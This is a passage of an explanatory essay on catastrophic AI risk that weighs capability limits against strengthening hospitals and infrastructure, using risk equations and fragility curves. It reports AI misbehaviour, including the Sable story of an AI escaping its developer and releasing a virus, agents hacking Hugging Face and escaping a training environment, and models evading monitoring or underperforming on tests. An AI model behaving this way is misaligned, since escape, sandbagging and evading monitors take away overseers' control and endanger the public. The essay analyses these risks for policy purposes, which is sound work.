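Both parts of the model have precedents. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* describes an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty targets and the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. For vulnerability, the precedent is WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England in May 2017 without any help from AI. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept for its own use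 until hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it.

| | In the hospital attack | Policies it brings into view |
|---|---|---|
| **Root causes** | Software sellers seldom pay for the damage their flaws cause; intelligence services keep some flaws secret; hospitals have little influence over either | Liability for careless software makers; rules on when agencies must disclose flaws |
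| **Dynamic pressures** | Hospitals put more of their work on computers and buy from the same few suppliers; old software accumulates faster than staff can repair it | Public money for upkeep; purchasing rules that keep several suppliers in use |
| **Unsafe conditions** | Unrepaired flaws; one network for scanners, records and backups; nurses who have never worked on paper | Separate networks; offline backups; paper drills; agreements to take one another's patients |
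| **Hazard** | The gang, and a model that does most of the work | Checks on customers; monitoring for misuse; models that refuse; arrests |

A capability test would lead an analyst to the bottom row. The other rows contain policies that no AI company can carry out. Several are the responsibility of officials who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI, such as those who write hospital purchasing rules.

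Recent failures suggest that the upper rows matter even without an attacker. In November 2026, Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines, several banks and Apple all suffered outages within about a week. Schneier (2026), in *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, judges that the outages were unrelated, that no cyberattack caused them and that AI does not seem to have caused them either. Schneier makes an exception for a classified government network that also failed, about which the public may never learn more. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, agrees that neglect contributed, citing America's "digital deficit" and a government that is bad at technology, but also blames a growing number of AI attackers and companies that rush out software fixes. They disagree about how much AI contributed, but on either account, infrastructure was fragile enough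 to fail under pressures much milder than a determined attack.

The table has the same weakness as the account of Mexico City's earthquake, because it doesn't weight the factors it lists. Offline backups might take a hospital a few months to install and would help against almost any gang, while liability reform might take a decade and work through incentives that are hard to predict. One region's hospital crisis is also not a catastrophe by itself, but it could become part of one if the same attack reached hundreds of hospitals and the power companies that supply them. For catastrophic risk, the small number of shared suppliers is therefore probably the most important entry in the table.

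The policies also interfere with one another. Liu and colleagues warn that attempts to remove vulnerabilities can create new ones, as in Thompson's account of hurried repairs that break the systems they were supposed to protect. A hospital that installs every repair within hours gives attackers less time to use a flaw, but it is also more likely to shut down its own systems with a faulty update.

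## The case for putting the hazard first

A hospital group that fears an AI-enabled attack can buy offline backups, separate its networks and train its nurses to work on paper, and every other hospital can do the same. Alternatively, the company that makes the AI model can stop it from helping attackers, or decide not to build it. People who would put the hazard first prefer to focus on the company when the risk is catastrophic. They argue that developers create the hazard by choice, that some AI systems would overwhelm any defence, and that a few companies are easier to govern than billions of people.

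### A hazard that people build

People can't prevent earthquakes, so a town on a fault has to strengthen its houses. But some natural hazards are partly preventable, such as the landslides that Zanotti and colleagues attribute to logging and land abuse. They concede that governments can sometimes remove a technological hazard altogether, as several did by banning asbestos. A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, exists only because a company gathered thousands of chips and spent months training it. If no company trains such a model, there is no hazard from it to defend against.

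In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Aguirre (2023) concludes that humanity can choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. Aguirre would start with hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks. Below those limits, companies could keep working on AI that people understand and control. Similarly, the asbestos bans took one material away from builders without stopping construction.

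Asbestos also shows the danger of delay. The bans came decades after doctors had linked the dust to lung disease, and many old buildings still contain asbestos. A published AI model is even harder to withdraw, because anyone who has downloaded its weights can easily copy them. The argument from choice is therefore strong for capabilities that nobody has created yet, fairly strong for models that run only on their developers' computers, and weak for models that are already public.

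It also matters who is choosing. A company that declines to build a dangerous model removes only its own contribution to the hazard, and it may expect a rival to build the model anyway. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote that stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. They thought someone would build it because the benefits were so large and the cost of building it was falling.

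### Hazards that exceed any defence

In their chapter, Liu and colleagues mostly argue for studying vulnerability, but they exempt a small set of hazards so large that reducing vulnerability or exposure would hardly matter. One example is a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this region of space uninhabitable. Another depends on the philosophical hypothesis that the universe is a computer simulation, which somebody could switch off. Grain reserves and spare hospital beds would save no one in either case. Liu and colleagues see no remedy except dealing with the hazard directly.

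In the risk equation, vulnerability to such a hazard is 1, and no affordable measure lowers it. Suppose the experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Halving that chance halves the expected deaths, but doubling the number of hospitals doesn't reduce them at all. In engineering terms, the fragility curve, which gives the probability that a system fails at each level of hazard intensity, is already at its maximum.

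Liu and colleagues do not list AI among their examples of this exception. But they summarise the usual worry about superintelligence as being that it would outmanoeuvre every attempt to persuade, control or coerce it, which sounds like a hazard of the same kind. They call work on that danger crucial and object only to treating it as the whole problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no defence would work against superintelligence. Engineers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line but use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody understands those numbers well enough to know what the model will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system trained to succeed at hard tasks to pursue aims persistently, and those aims to differ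 from what its developers intended. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with strange aims would have no reason to preserve people and some reason to remove them, since people use resources and might build a rival.

The next step, that people would lose, concerns vulnerability. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how it would happen. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, where a person can predict the result but not the moves. They illustrate the idea with a story about an AI called Sable, which copies itself out of its developer's control, acquires money and secretly releases a virus that causes cancers. The survivors give AI systems more and more computing power to find treatments, and more robots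 to replace lost workers. Sable gains its power through the recovery itself, so better recovery plans might not have helped.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers would get no second attempt. A company can test its methods of control only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Engineers learned to build for earthquakes by studying collapsed buildings, but nobody would be left to study this failure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on work towards superintelligence. They suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

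The comparison with chess leaves out people's head start. Stockfish would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only a king and pawns, and people begin with control of nearly every power station, factory and port. Whether superintelligence belongs in the same category as the runaway physics experiment depends largely on how much of an advantage that control gives people and how long they keep it.

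### Physical limits and checkpoints

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* after several leading AI researchers signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Their reply focuses on control of the physical world. They observe that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they think AI cannot do any of these on its own. People supply AI's electricity, chips and cables, so it has good reason to keep them alive. To manage without people, it would need automated mines, ships, chip factories and power stations, and automated logistics connecting them.

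Richards and colleagues expect automation to take a long time, because robots improve more slowly than software, which anyone can copy instantly. At each stage, people could notice the danger and intervene. They could do the same before AI gained control over weapons of mass destruction, since governments would first have to build a system that allowed it. An AI could also trick people into acting for it, and Richards and colleagues recommend countering this with training and protective software, which already work against email fraud. They do not say extinction is impossible, and they accept that flawed, unintelligent AI could kill millions if a state connected it to nuclear weapons. They conclude that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is too unlikely to rank with pandemics and nuclear war.

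Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to the point about dependence. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them and be helpful until it can replace them. A checkpoint is useful only if someone stops there, but the company that automates a mine or a port will see lower costs, and its government will see growth. The claim about slow robotics also dates from 2023 and is the part of the reply most likely to become outdated.

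The checkpoints had a small test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People noticed and intervened, as Richards and colleagues would predict, but only after the break-in. The reply also offers little reassurance about misuse, because a terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen does not need automated mines.

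Still, Richards and colleagues expose a gap in the argument that defence is hopeless. Their checkpoints are features of society. A country that keeps people in charge of its power stations, ports and weapons is less vulnerable to a rogue system than one that has handed them over. If so, the exception for extreme hazards covers a superintelligence that already controls its own supplies, but vulnerability still matters before that point. Someone who accepts this could still put the hazard first by arguing that competing companies will hand over control too quickly.

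### A few companies or billions of people

Perhaps a dozen companies train models near the frontier, few enough that one inspector could visit them all in a month. They depend on an even narrower supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. But AI might harm any of more than eight billion people, who depend on many hospitals, water companies and local governments.

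Protection of the ozone layer shows how valuable it can be to concentrate on the hazard. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict the gases, which relatively few chemical companies made, rather than concentrate on hats and sunscreen for everyone. They have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. But the chemical companies could sell affordable substitutes, and none of them expected to gain a decisive military or commercial lead by making more of the gases than its rivals, whereas AI developers and their governments do expect such a lead from AI.

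Bernardi and colleagues argue that more organisations acquire a given capability as it becomes cheaper. The advantage of having only a few developers to govern therefore applies mainly to the newest capabilities.

### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This differs from the view they published with Sutskever in 2023. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

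Their preferred measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or part of a word). If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability were one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

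Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed such limits about a week earlier. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal at length. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they reached a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limit would restrict capabilities directly but affect dangerous tendencies only indirectly, by giving researchers time to learn how to detect them.

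Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

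| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A 2023 agreement among developers to go no lower than GPT-4's loss would have restrained very little of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

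凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan. A company could avoid the limit, giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able. And if developers limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to reduce the hazard could therefore restrain capabilities but encourage dangerous tendencies, which are also part of the hazard.

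Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, and smaller pieces are easier to guess. The same per-token limit would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to it than they are. The two companies can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

These objections are reasons not to use loss as the only measure, but they do not rule out limits. Pachocki had already proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements". Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. These measures cover more of the hazard than loss does, though a developer can also train a model to underperform on a capability test.

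Loss has one advantage over the older idea of limiting computation, because it reflects improvements in efficiency. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers only models above that figure. Aguirre's hard limits on computation would have to fall repeatedly to restrain the same capabilities.

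No shared limits exist yet, so there is no evidence that they work. As Constantin notes, the November proposal does not include a value for the first limit, an inspector or a penalty. There is some evidence that companies can restrain themselves. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing the danger of AI improving itself. Both companies chose when to stop and when to resume, and neither pause shows that a rival would have waited too.

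### Legal limits

A company that expects its rivals to continue has reason to want a law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. They include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. One version would keep developers from using their newest internal models for AI research for a set number of days after training. This would limit how fast the hazard grows but not how large it eventually becomes.

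The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would give the government a similar power. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies and block dangerous models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to correct dangerous tendencies. The draft would therefore address more of the hazard than a limit on loss would, and a company could not opt out when the limit became expensive.

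It is not law, so any evidence about its effects has to come from elsewhere. Most of its measures would also take 18 months to start, while the 22-point gain in the table above took only the 11 months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o and o3. An American statute would have little direct power over a developer in China that trains its models there and gives them away.

### Chips and the open-weight lag

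American chip controls target those developers. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier controls covered the chips themselves, and Chinese companies had avoided them by renting computers abroad. The rule affects the future capabilities of Chinese models, but not American models, models already in circulation or anyone's intentions.

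Some evidence suggests that scarce chips slow developers down. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not achieve. Shortage also gives companies a stronger reason to make training more efficient, and the Claude figures show how much efficiency can accomplish.

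Chinese companies matter here partly because they make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can switch off once downloaded. The lag between the frontier and these models therefore roughly measures how long restrictions on the leading companies keep a capability out of general reach. At the end of 2026 that lag is some months, in line with Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier.

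Open-weight models can fall further behind the leading models in ability even if the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the later of two successive two-year periods, with the acceleration dating from April 2024. If the leading models improve twice as fast and open-weight models remain three months behind, the difference in ability doubles. This helps defenders who have access to the leading models, but it does not give them more time before attackers reach any particular level of ability.

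### Long enough, at tolerable cost

How long a delay needs to last depends on its purpose. Brockman describes a "defenders window", when people can use frontier AI to strengthen their defences before similar models become widely available. A few months may be enough to repair an important software flaw if the people responsible act promptly. If developers are waiting for reliable monitoring, nobody knows how long they will need, and Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to become less effective as capabilities improve. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the limit has to hold in every country until researchers solve a problem that may take them decades.

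The drawbacks grow with the length and reach of the limit. Delaying one model by six weeks does little harm to patients and scientists. A long worldwide limit could postpone medicines and security tools, and it would need inspectors wherever anyone could assemble enough chips. Governments might use the same inspections to watch their citizens, or to keep powerful models for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept nearly all of these drawbacks because they think everyone will die otherwise, but someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would not.

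Anyone who puts the hazard first therefore has to show that a particular limit would delay a particular danger long enough to matter, and that the delay is worth its drawbacks. For the most extreme hazards, even a delay with serious drawbacks could be justified. For capabilities that will be in downloadable models within months, supporters of limits have yet to show that any of these measures can extend the delay to years.

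## How to calculate which reduction lowers expected harm most

Someone who accepts the case for both protecting societies and restraining models still has to decide where to spend the next million dollars. A third position is that neither has priority in principle, and the money should go wherever it prevents the most expected harm. The best use of the money can differ from one risk to another and change as the cheap measures run out.

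### The cost of each halving

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates the risk equation with driving. A driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. Most drivers should start with the seatbelt because it takes almost no effort, not because vulnerability matters more than hazard.

If expected harm is a product of several factors, halving any one of them halves the total, so the choice depends on what each halving costs. Suppose AI-enabled attacks on a country's hospitals would kill 400 people a year on average. Restrictions on models would halve the number of attacks for $300 million, and offline backups would halve the deaths per attack for $100 million. Either would save 200 lives a year, so the backups should come first. Once they are in place, the restrictions would save only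 100 lives a year. They might still be the best next step, because halving the deaths per attack again would also save 100 lives a year but could require duplicating equipment in every hospital, at a cost of $500 million.

Past deaths do not show these costs, even where vulnerability explains most of the deaths. Suppose equal shaking kills ten people in one town and 500 in another. Vulnerability accounts for the whole difference, so the second town could be much safer, but the death counts do not show what safer houses would cost or what it would cost to reduce the hazard. No amount of money can reduce the hazard of an earthquake, which leaves vulnerability as the only thing to reduce. An AI developer, however, may be able to halve a hazard with a few weeks' work. In that case, even a society whose weaknesses explain most of its past losses should reduce the hazard first.

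### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the same reasoning to extinction. They break its probability, p, into three parts:

**p = c × g × e**

Here c is the probability that a threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. They call these phases origin, scaling and endgame, and match them with three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. They use "resilience" only for humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. Prevention mostly addresses the hazard, while response and resilience mostly address vulnerability and coping capacity.

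They recommend asking which of the three probabilities people can halve the most times, rather than which can fall by the most percentage points. If c is 20 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 10 per cent, their product p is 1 per cent, and halving any of them lowers p to 0.5 per cent. Taking ten percentage points off c has the same effect, but taking ten points off g lowers p only to 0.8 per cent.

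A probability close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be a global one, and emergency services can do little about that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

Two of their other examples show how the rule could lead to different priorities for different AI risks. In one, terrorists release an engineered pathogen, which spreads from person to person in many steps, and each step is a chance to respond. In the other, an AI agent learns unexpectedly fast and kills people so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. It might become a global threat in a single step, and it could anticipate the survivors' plans. If g and e are both close to 100 per cent for such an agent, nearly all the feasible ways to halve the expected harm are in prevention.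 Someone applying the rule to both risks could therefore favour vaccines and hospitals against pandemics but limits on development against superintelligence.

The rule works even when nobody knows the total risk. Cotton-Barratt thought the chance of a collapsed civilisation going extinct could plausibly be more than 10 per cent or less than 0.1 per cent (podcast interview, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Across that range p changes a hundredfold, but halving c is still worth exactly as much as halving g. The total does matter for deciding how much to spend altogether, or how to divide money between AI and asteroids.

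Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should cover all three layers, because the cheap measures in each one run out, while a small budget may be best spent entirely on one. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt imagines that people have worked hard to keep dangerous biological agents away from terrorists but have never studied how to slow an engineered pandemic. That neglect would suggest that cheap ways to slow one remain. This reasoning gives some support to the complaint that AI researchers neglect vulnerability, though researchers also neglect some subjects because they have found nothing useful to do.

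Hendrycks and Mazeika worry less about diminishing returns when extinction is at stake. They measure reliability in "nines": 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Each added nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. If the chance of extinction falls from 1 per cent a century to 0.1 per cent and stays there, civilisation lasts about 100,000 years on average instead of 10,000. But this lowers the risk in the coming century by only 0.9 percentage points, whereas the previous nine, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, lowered it by 9. Someone who mainly values people alive this century will therefore stop adding nines much sooner than someone who values the distant future. The longer lifespan depends on the risk staying low for a thousand centuries, which no safeguard adopted today can guarantee.

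### When halving one factor does not halve the risk

The equation p = c × g × e is exact, because g and e are conditional probabilities. But it is doubtful that people can change one factor without changing the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider such interactions. They mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

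Prevention can also leave a worse mix of threats. Suppose ten attacks would each cause a catastrophe. Amateurs plan eight of them, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming global, and experts plan the other two, each with a 90 per cent chance. On average, 2.6 global catastrophes would follow. Safeguards that stop five of the amateur attacks would halve the number of catastrophes but reduce the average number of global ones by only 19 per cent, to 2.1. Attackers who switch to weaker targets when defences improve would reduce the benefit further.

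Interactions can also make the original estimate too low. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats expected harm as the product of the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how widely the damage spreads (its "blast radius"). Severity depends on how much of the damage people can reverse, and recovery is worst when the damage is greatest because a capable attacker deletes the records that investigators need and moves faster than the repairs.

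For example, suppose half of all attacks hit one bank, which fails to recover 20 per cent of its losses, and the other half hit nine banks of the same size, which fail to recover 80 per cent. Multiplying the average number of banks hit, five, by the average unrecovered share, 50 per cent, gives a permanent loss of 2.5 banks' worth per attack, but the true average is 3.7. Multiplying averages also hides which reduction would help most. Halving the unrecovered share in the large attacks would remove almost half of the true average loss, while halving it in the small attacks would remove about 1 per cent.

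Making one route harder reduces the risk less when an attacker has alternatives. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the probabilities of the stages an attacker must complete, but note that some stages can succeed in more than one way. A person whose DNA order is refused may look for another source of the pathogen. If each of two independent routes has a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent. Halving the chance on one route lowers this only to 52 per cent.

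The equation also fails if it involves dividing by zero. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the risk equation by dividing by people's ability to cope. They suggest that this ability may be zero once people lose control of a strong AI system, which would make the risk limitless. Taken literally, this means that halving the hazard would not lower the risk, since half of infinity is still infinity. They call their equation "notional", so they may not intend this reading. Using probabilities avoids the problem, because an inability to cope only raises e to 100 per cent, and halving c still halves p.

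### Fragility curves

A single number for vulnerability is too simple for another reason. A brick house that survives a tremor may collapse in a great earthquake. Engineers therefore use fragility curves instead. GEM's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, part of the documentation for the Global Earthquake Model's software, gives the most widely used form:

**P(failure at intensity a) = Φ(ln(a/θ) / β)**

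The strength of the system is θ, the intensity at which failure is 50 per cent likely. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the distance between a and θ into a probability. A small β makes the curve almost a step, so the system survives nearly everything below θ and fails in nearly everything above it. A larger β gives a gentle S-shape. β reflects both the system itself and how well engineers understand it. ERDC, the research centre of the US Army Corps of Engineers, associates steps with brittle or very well understood systems and S-shapes with elastic or poorly understood ones.

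With β at 0.5, a value that also appears in ERDC's examples, doubling the strength of a system has these effects:

| Intensity (a) | Chance of failure, θ = 1 | Chance of failure, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 8% |
| 2 | 92% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 92% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Doubling the strength prevents five out of six failures at an intensity of 1, but fewer than one in a thousand at an intensity of 10. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which row of the table applies. People who emphasise vulnerability usually describe events near the top, such as a criminal attack on a hospital. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that would be more intense than anything in the table.

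The bottom row is also the least certain. *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations* (2017) attributes the formula's popularity largely to computational convenience. *Fragility Modeling of Power Grid Infrastructure for Addressing Climate Change Risks* (2025) notes that curves based on observed damage are scarce and mostly cover low intensities. Figures for extreme events therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

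Failure also differs from damage. *Vulnerability Modeling for the Adaptation of Physical Systems to Climate Change Extremes* (2026) distinguishes fragility curves from vulnerability curves, which give the expected rate of damage at each intensity. A very strong attack might close even a well-prepared hospital, but its preparations could still affect how many patients die before it reopens.

### Hazard curves and the break-even point

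To know which rows matter most, a planner needs a hazard curve, which shows how often events exceed each level of intensity. A simple version is k₀ × a⁻ᵏ, where a is the intensity, k₀ is the yearly number of events stronger than intensity 1, and k describes how quickly stronger events become rarer. Doubling the intensity makes events eight times rarer if k is 3, but only about 1.4 times rarer if k is 0.5.

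Multiplying the frequency of each intensity by the chance of failure, and adding up the results, gives the number of failures per year. In a 2002 paper on steel-framed buildings, the earthquake engineer C. Allin Cornell and colleagues reduced this sum to a closed form:

**failures per year = k₀ × θ⁻ᵏ × exp(k²β²/2)**

The first two terms give the frequency of events stronger than θ. The exponential term corrects for the chance that the system is weaker or stronger than θ. Weaker events are more common, so unexpected weakness adds more failures than unexpected strength removes.

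Doubling θ divides the failures by 2ᵏ, and halving the frequency of events divides them by 2, so the two measures are equally effective when k is 1. In the next table, one event per century is stronger than intensity 1, θ starts at 1, and β starts at 0.5.

| k | Failures per 1,000 years | After doubling θ | After halving the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.8 | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
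| 0.5 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

When k is 3, most failures come from moderate events that a stronger system would survive, but when k is 0.5, many come from events that would still cause failure if θ were doubled. Doubling θ is the better purchase if it costs less than k times as much as halving the frequency, assuming each further halving costs the same. That limit is three times the cost of a halving when k is 3, and half the cost when k is 0.5.

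A low k favours measures that make hazardous events rarer, but not measures that make them less intense. The fragility formula depends only on the ratio of intensity a to strength θ, so halving the intensity of every event prevents exactly as many failures as doubling the strength of the system. Arresting criminals makes attacks rarer, whereas weakening the models they use may make each attack less intense. When k is below 1, the calculation favours arrests over both weaker models and stronger hospitals.

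Differences within a society also affect expected harm. With k at 3, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut failures from 30.8 to 13.2 per 1,000 years, a larger reduction than halving the frequency of attacks would achieve. If β reflects real differences between hospitals, this supports strengthening the weakest ones first. But β may only reflect uncertainty about them, in which case a survey would improve the estimate without making any hospital safer.

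The closed form counts every failure equally, which is a serious limitation for catastrophes. If the harm from each failure is instead proportional to the intensity of the event, doubling θ divides expected harm by only 2ᵏ⁻¹, and the break-even point rises from k = 1 to k = 2. If k is 1 or less, expected harm is infinite unless there is a limit on how bad an event can be, such as the death of everyone. With such a limit and k well below 1, most of the expected harm comes from events near the limit, so strengthening hospitals would hardly change it, but making events rarer would still reduce it in proportion.

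### A hazard that keeps growing

AI models may be far more capable in 2050 than they are today, whereas earthquakes will probably be no stronger. Suppose every possible attack doubles in intensity each period while the frequency of attacks stays the same. An attack that starts at intensity 1 reaches 2 after one period and 4 after two. If the strength θ is 1, the chance of failure rises from 50 per cent to 92 and then 99.7 per cent. If θ is 2, it rises from 8 per cent to 50 and then 92 per cent. Doubling θ therefore delays the same chance of failure by one period.

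The yearly number of failures also grows by a factor of 2ᵏ each period. Doubling θ cancels one period's growth for any k, so the society would have to double its strength every period to keep the risk constant. Halving the frequency of attacks offsets 1/k periods of growth, which is a third of a period if k is 3 and two periods if k is 0.5.

Power companies face a milder version of this problem. *Fragility Modeling of Power Grid Infrastructure for Addressing Climate Change Risks* explains that equipment designed for one intensity of weather becomes more likely to fail when climate change makes the weather more severe. Accumulated damage can also shift the fragility curve, so a grid may weaken while storms get stronger. Similarly, a hospital group that spends its reserves recovering from one attack could be weaker when it faces a stronger one.

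If it lasts, slowing the growth of intensity has a larger effect than any single halving. Suppose a speed limit on AI development made intensity double every two periods instead of every period. After six periods, intensity would be 8 times its starting level instead of 64 times, which has the same effect as doubling θ three times. Doubling society's strength every two periods would achieve the same result without the speed limit. Which is easier depends on how long a period lasts and how quickly hospitals, power companies and governments can improve.

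### What AI risk models can estimate

Applying these curves to AI is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a hazard curve for AI catastrophes and there is no agreed scale for their intensity. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) analyses how sudden jumps in AI systems' behaviour could make rare extreme events dominate the total risk, which would correspond to a low k. But Perrier also notes that data are scarce and warns that knowing an AI system's parameters does not automatically reveal the distribution of catastrophes.

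*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats models' capabilities as the hazard in most cases and traces the steps from those capabilities to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, but it doesn't estimate probabilities. This kind of analysis can show where people could intervene, but not which intervention would prevent the most harm for its cost.

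Anterola and colleagues try to estimate how much harm AI adds through cybercrime. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. One of their inputs is a test in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The first two models to succeed came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten, up from three in an earlier evaluation. With only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent.

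Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm. Nearly three-quarters of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, so the figure is of little use for estimating catastrophic harm. It also scales with an estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime without AI, which is $500 billion with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers based many of the other inputs on their own judgement, and they present the result as an illustration rather than a forecast.

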